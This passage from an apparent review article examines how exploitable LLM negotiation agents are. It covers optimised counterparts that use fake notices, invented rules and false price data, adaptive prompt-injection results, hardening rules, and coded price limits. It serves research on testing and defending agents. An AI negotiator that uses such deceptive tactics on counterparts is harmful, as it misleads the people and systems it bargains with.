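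GPT-5.2 calculated correctly every time but came sixth overall, with an average of 50% of the surplus, while GPT-5, an older model, came first with 58%. GPT-5 also took 60% of the surplus when it bargained with business students over the price of a property, but it was always the buyer, which may explain part of its advantage. In a seven-term job negotiation where both sides played both roles, the students took 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students had just finished a negotiation course, which makes them stronger opponents than most, but in a class exercise they could not try dozens of approaches and keep the most profitable one.

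Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the deals models made were at least as good for them as walking away. The rate was 99.8% for GPT-5.2, and the lowest for any model was 95.0%. These rates are high partly because Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models and kept only those that passed tests of this ability, including a case in which no deal could suit both sides.

One of their experiments shows that improving a model's results in self-play can also make it easier to exploit. They added a module that has the model track what both sides want and plan each round. When GPT-4.1 negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, the module raised the joint gain from 80.5% to 89.5% of the maximum. But against other models, GPT-4.1's share of the surplus fell from 48% to 43%, and the proportion of its deals that were worse than its outside option rose from 2.2% to 7.0%.

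The broadest evidence on capability comes from *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties and decided which shared projects to fund. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker ones. Agents began taking more than a fair share at capability levels within the range of current leading models. Differences in capability mattered least in treaty bargaining.

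An earlier version, the Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines a fair share. For items and treaties, it compares each result with Nash's bargaining solution. For shared projects, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays according to how much it values the project. Agents most clearly took more than their fair share in the item and treaty games. When money for projects was scarce, they mainly struggled to coordinate at all.

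A larger reasoning budget did not reliably lead to better deals. Liang and Xu similarly found that varying GPT-5.2's reasoning effort shortened negotiations but did not change how the surplus was divided. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capable agents do not always do better when the two sides' interests conflict strongly. *LLM Rationalis?* concludes more broadly that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but it tested only four.

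All of these studies measure results against ordinary opponents: other models with standard prompts, copies of the same model, or students. None of them optimised a counterpart against each model, so they can show that a capable model makes fewer unforced errors but not how much a determined counterpart could take from it. Cosentino and colleagues similarly warn against inferring strategic competence from good final outcomes.

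The six targets in the profit-driven search provide the only direct evidence here on whether more capable models better resist an optimised counterpart, and that evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 held up best overall. But GPT-OSS-120B, which has nearly four times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, gave the optimised counterpart more than Qwen3-32B did in every game, though only slightly more in the 100-point game.

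GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage unrelated to its own resistance. If Zhang and colleagues are right that stronger agents take more from weaker ones, a target's results depend on the gap between the two sides as well as on its own ability. GPT-5.2 played the counterpart in every search, so it faced an equal when it was the target, while some of the other five targets probably faced a stronger model. Repeating the searches with a weaker counterpart and with a stronger one would show whether GPT-5.2 still does better than the others.

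## How close does a search come to the true worst case?

GPT-5.2 resisted the optimised counterpart better than the other five targets did, but each of its scores came from a single search of at most 60 prompts. A longer search, or one with a stronger model playing the counterpart, might have found a much worse result for GPT-5.2.

### Why every search result is a lower bound

The best response earns at least as much as the best strategy a search finds, but the search doesn't show how much more it could earn. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play every candidate prompt, and a stronger model might carry out the same instructions more skilfully. The rewriting is also partly random, so a second search from the same plain prompt could find a different strategy. Repeating a search from several starting prompts would show how much its result depends on luck. But even searches that agree could all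 miss a better strategy if the rewriting model never proposes it.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attacks on AI agents in settings other than bargaining. Attackers succeeded in at most 1% of attempts when only their first turn counted, but in 8.3% to 19.0% when they could adapt over 15 rounds.

The worst case also depends on what the counterpart knows. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player earns more when their choices match and the other earns more when they differ. A predictable player can be exploited, so the safest plan is to choose at random. In the symmetrical version, the models in the matching role almost always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. The three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Because Foster varied the order, the models picked each action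 about half the time, and their choices looked random. With prizes of $10 and $20, an opponent who did not know the order would earn $15 on average, while one who knew it would earn nearly $20. A search limited to opponents without that knowledge would not find this weakness.

The rules of a game sometimes limit how much the counterpart can earn. In the 100-point game, the limit is 70, because the target can give up at most 100 points and the counterpart has a cost of 30. Apart from sampling noise, the true worst case therefore lies between the figure the search found and the limit set by the rules. The last column of the table assumes that prices cannot fall below zero.

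| Game | Counterpart's surplus against GPT-OSS-120B | Counterpart's surplus against GPT-5.2 | Most the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-point game | 65.00 | 39.10 | 70 |
| First-price auction | 29.15 | 16.80 | 30 |
| Bilateral trade | 60.26 | 36.75 | 80 |
| Project funding | 70.00 | 31.30 | 70 |

Against GPT-OSS-120B, a better search could have added at most 5 points in three of the four games. Against GPT-5.2, the room for improvement ranges from 13 to 43 points, so its lead over the other targets may partly reflect a search that stopped too early.

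### Selection bias

Luck can inflate the winning prompt's score during a search. Suppose that 12 versions of a prompt are equally good. Each gets the target to accept a 60/40 split in 35% of episodes and gets no deal in the rest, so each earns 21 on average. If the program plays five episodes with each version, the scores differ by chance, and the version it keeps will have an average score of about 42, twice what it really earns. This is selection bias, which arises because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be one that luck has raised. With 20 episodes per version, the winner's score would still be about 32.

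In symbols, let C be the set of versions that the search tries, ŝ(c) the score of version c in the search, s(c) its true average, and ĉ the version that the program chooses. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{c \in C} \hat{s}(c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{c \in C} s(c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(\hat{c})\big]$$

The winner's search score is, on average, higher than what that version really earns, and the winner may earn less than the best version in the set would. The true worst case is what the best response over all possible strategies would earn, which is at least as much as the best version in the set. The winner's search score could therefore be above or below the true worst case, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

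Wang and colleagues removed this bias by running new episodes for every chosen prompt. If the program chose the wrong version, the new average is lower than it could have been, but it is still a valid lower bound. Foster avoids the same bias with a fixed set of replies by choosing the opponent's best action on half of them and scoring it on the other half.

Results from new episodes still contain sampling noise. The interval for GPT-5.2 in the 100-point game has a lower end of about 25, so the cautious conclusion is that a best response earns at least that much.

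### A benchmark with a calculated ceiling

A lower bound is easier to judge when researchers can calculate the true answer. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) can do this for TERMS-Bench because its counterparts are programs whose rules they wrote.

A model negotiates to buy or sell one item over at most ten rounds. Its opponent is a program with a private price limit, a level of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program decides whether to accept, walk away or name a new price. GPT-5.2 writes a message to accompany that decision but cannot change it. The program makes smaller concessions to an agent that concedes quickly, and it never walks away before the fifth round.

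Each model plays the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price is acceptable to both sides. The program has six styles, including a hardball style that applies pressure. Zhang and colleagues wrote the hardball style in advance and did not adapt it to each model, so it is not a best response.

The ceiling is the profit an ideal player would make bargaining against the program. The calculation starts at the last round, finds the most profitable move for every belief the player might hold about the counterpart, and then works back one round at a time. The ideal player sees the intended tone of each message, while a real agent has to infer it. The ceiling is approximate because the calculation uses a coarse grid of possible limits and urgency levels. In some cases, a model that received all the hidden information did slightly better than the ideal player.

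| Agent | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus over all such negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

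Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal at least 95% of the time, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most deals but took about 17 points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best models earned only about three quarters of what the ideal player would have.

### How far a prompt search got

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt could close this gap. They used GEPA, a program in which a language model reviews recent attempts and rewrites the prompt. The agent was GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the rewriting. Claude was given only information that the agent could have seen in a real negotiation, namely the agent's offers, the replies, any broken rules and the score. Wang and colleagues' rewriting step uses only the earlier prompt.

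This search improves the agent under test, not its opponent, so it does not show how exploitable GPT-5 is. But the problem is mathematically the same as in an exploitation search, which is to find the prompt that earns the most against a fixed opponent. Here the opponent is a program, and the best response to it has been calculated, so the experiment is a useful check on prompt search in general.

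An agent's score was its share of the surplus, minus half a point for a serious rule violation. When no deal could suit both sides, the agent scored 1 for ending without a deal and 0 for agreeing to one. GEPA rewrote the prompt using 72 training and 144 validation negotiations, and Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 1,800 others. The average test score, leaving out the penalty, rose from 0.674 to 0.776. This closed 38% of the gap to the ideal player, which implies that the ideal player would score about 0.94. On the validation set, the search closed 25% of the gap.

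The no-deal cases raise all of these figures. If GPT-5 handled nearly all of them correctly, its share of the surplus in the other negotiations rose from about 0.51 to 0.66. The evolved prompt made GPT-5 more selective, and it reached about seven fewer deals per hundred negotiations but earned more from the deals it made. The prompt is mostly textbook advice, such as opening near one's favourable extreme and making smaller concessions over time.

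The experiment also shows why a large test set matters. On the validation set, serious violations fell from 0.69% to zero, a difference of only one negotiation out of 144. On the test set, the rate rose from 0.33% to 0.94%, or from 6 negotiations to 17.

The score of 0.776 shows how much room remained only when compared with the calculated ceiling. Some of that room was probably beyond the reach of any prompt. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the program's rules, its style, and the counterpart's urgency and stance, and its share of the surplus rose only from 0.56 to 0.64. When they also revealed the counterpart's price limit, the share rose to 0.97. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing information, so closing 38% of it is a better result than it sounds.

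The 38% figure does not carry over to searches against language models. No message can change the program's price, so GEPA could not find exploits such as false notices or invented rules. Exploits of that kind do work on language models, and some are easy to find.

### Hardening the target

The warnings that Wang and colleagues gave their targets provide further evidence about what the search had found. They started with the episodes that left a target worse off than if it had refused and, in the auction, those in which the counterpart earned at least 25. Each target model read its own bad episodes and summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules. Wang and colleagues put the list at the start of the target's prompt and ran the same counterpart against it again. The table shows the target's average surplus in the 100-point game.

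| Target | Before the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |

Average surplus also became positive in bilateral trade and project funding, and the counterpart no longer earned 25 or more in any auction. The reported intervals around these gains are too narrow because they seem to ignore the variation between episodes before the rules were introduced. For GPT-5.2, that variation alone would widen the interval from about ±1.6 points to nearly ±5, but the gain of 22.40 is much larger.

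A few lines of text removed most of the damage, so the search had found particular mistakes rather than a general inability to bargain. But this test does not show how exploitable the hardened targets are, because the search had fitted the old counterpart's prompt to the target without the rules. If the new rules tell the target to distrust official notices, for example, the old counterpart keeps sending them, as its prompt instructs, and earns little. A new search would drop the notices after a round or two and might find that the target believes a story about a cheaper supplier. Measuring how much an adaptive opponent could still take requires optimising a counterpart against the hardened target.

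Work on prompt injection shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they adapt to the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which an outside program revises after seeing how the defended model responds. Averaged over several defences on Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive ones 41.8%. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

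*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a test that researchers could copy for negotiators. It built a guard for AI agents, then reran its original attack search against the finished guard. It kept the attack types, the number of attempts and the three rounds of refinement the same, so any change in the success rate came from the guard. The success rate of attacks on private data fell from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in the most difficult category it fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

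Wang and colleagues report, in one sentence of preliminary evidence, that most of their hardened target negotiators continued to do well against re-optimised counterparts, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures, so the size of the remaining loss is unknown. They also report results for these targets only against optimised counterparts. A target given a list of warnings may become suspicious of honest offers and lose good deals, and a test against the plain counterpart would show whether it does.

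### Transfer to other models and scenarios

Wang and colleagues do not report whether a prompt that beat one model also beat the others. Some winning messages are tied to their setting. For example, a fake price index for chip rental would need rewriting before anyone could use it to buy furniture. To measure transfer, researchers could optimise a prompt on some products and models and test it on the rest.

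TERMS-Bench offers some evidence that models' bargaining habits are stable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with price data for Amazon products, the models' ranking by surplus hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). Each model also kept its general style against all six kinds of counterpart. A weakness in how a model usually concedes may therefore appear in many settings, although TERMS-Bench does not test this with optimised opponents.

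Whether the model is buying or selling matters more. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share of the surplus per deal as sellers than as buyers, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was almost 14 points. In Wang and colleagues' bilateral trade game, the target is always the seller. If the same pattern holds against optimised counterparts, the results for that game understate what these models would lose as buyers.

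Live markets add another difficulty because the opponents change during the search. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent that played 117,280 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion while its developers reviewed the results every few hours and changed its strategy. Comparing results before and after each change would have mixed its effect with shifts in the pool of opponents, so for 45 hours in August 2026 they ran modified and unmodified copies in the same pool at the same time. They also found that their data pipeline had left out the agent's own wins, which had biased all of their live estimates. A firm that tests a negotiator on live customers could run into both problems.

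### What a coded price limit stops

A coded check that blocks losing deals defeats some of the tactics that the search found but leaves others untouched.

| Tactic | Effect of a coded price limit |
|---|---|
| Fake notice or false payoff rule that leads to a losing deal | Stopped, if the code calculates the value from the offer itself |
| Extreme opening offer, slow concessions, invented rival supplier | Still works down to the limit |
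| Asking for the target's limit | Still works, and the answer shows how far to push |
| False facts that the owner uses to set the limit, such as a legal price cap | Still works |
| Demands for extras such as free delivery or longer warranties | Still works, unless the code prices them |
| Persuading the target to bid low or refuse a good deal | Still works |

With a perfect check, the most the counterpart can earn falls from 70 to 40 in the 100-point game and project funding, and from 80 to 40 in bilateral trade. In the auction it stays at 30, because a bid of 1 for an item worth 30 breaks no limit. The optimised counterpart earned 36.75 from GPT-5.2 in bilateral trade, 3.25 below the maximum the check would allow.

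A check can also reveal the limit. If the code refuses low offers with a standard message and the model answers all others in its own words, a buyer can tell which offers reached the model. The buyer could then find a limit between $0 and $80 to the nearest dollar in about seven offers by halving the remaining range each time. The owner can prevent this by letting the model write every refusal.

Rules that stop agents from withdrawing concessions have a similar drawback. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues enforced such a rule, along with price limits, for every agent in their freight market. The rule keeps bargaining orderly, but a seller that has mistakenly offered $45 cannot return to $60.

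Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, go further by using a formula to decide every offer that a freight broker makes to a carrier. The language model only puts the offers into words. In simulations, brokers using the formula reached about as many deals and saved about as much as those using an unconstrained GPT-OSS-20B.

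The formula raises the offer from a minimum rate towards a target rate. If T is the number of rounds, the offer in round t is

$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta} (r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min})$$

β controls how early the broker concedes, and it is larger when the two rates are close together. With a minimum of $2,000, a target of $2,060 and ten rounds, β is 1, so the offer rises by $6 a round. If the target rate does not change, a carrier's best response is to refuse everything until the tenth round and then take $2,060. Flattery or fake notices cannot get it more, and the owner can calculate this worst case without a search. The carrier can get more only if it can influence the data behind the target rate.

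Removing free text from the negotiation is another option. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the counterpart's messages in TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about four more points of the surplus per deal. The counterpart was a program whose messages had no influence on its prices, so the models had been losing money by reacting to the wording.

### Searches on recent models

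As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have optimised a bargaining counterpart against a model released since mid-2026. The closest tests use scripted opponents or much simpler games.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, ran online shops for a simulated year. They bargained with suppliers whose prices and decisions came from a program, and about a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but in the middle on profit. The fraudulent suppliers followed the same rules in every run and did not adapt to each model. An optimised supplier could earn at least as much by copying them, so their gains are a lower bound on what it could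 earn.

Foster's matching pennies study tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The opponent has only two actions, so finding its best response means comparing two averages. In one version, Foster raised one of the matching player's prizes to $80 and left the others at $10 or $20. An unpredictable player would still choose each action half the time and earn $18.75 on average. All six models chose the action with the large prize in at least 95% of replies, and an opponent who expected this could hold them to about $10. A random-number tool helped the models follow probabilities that Foster prescribed, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose their own strategy.
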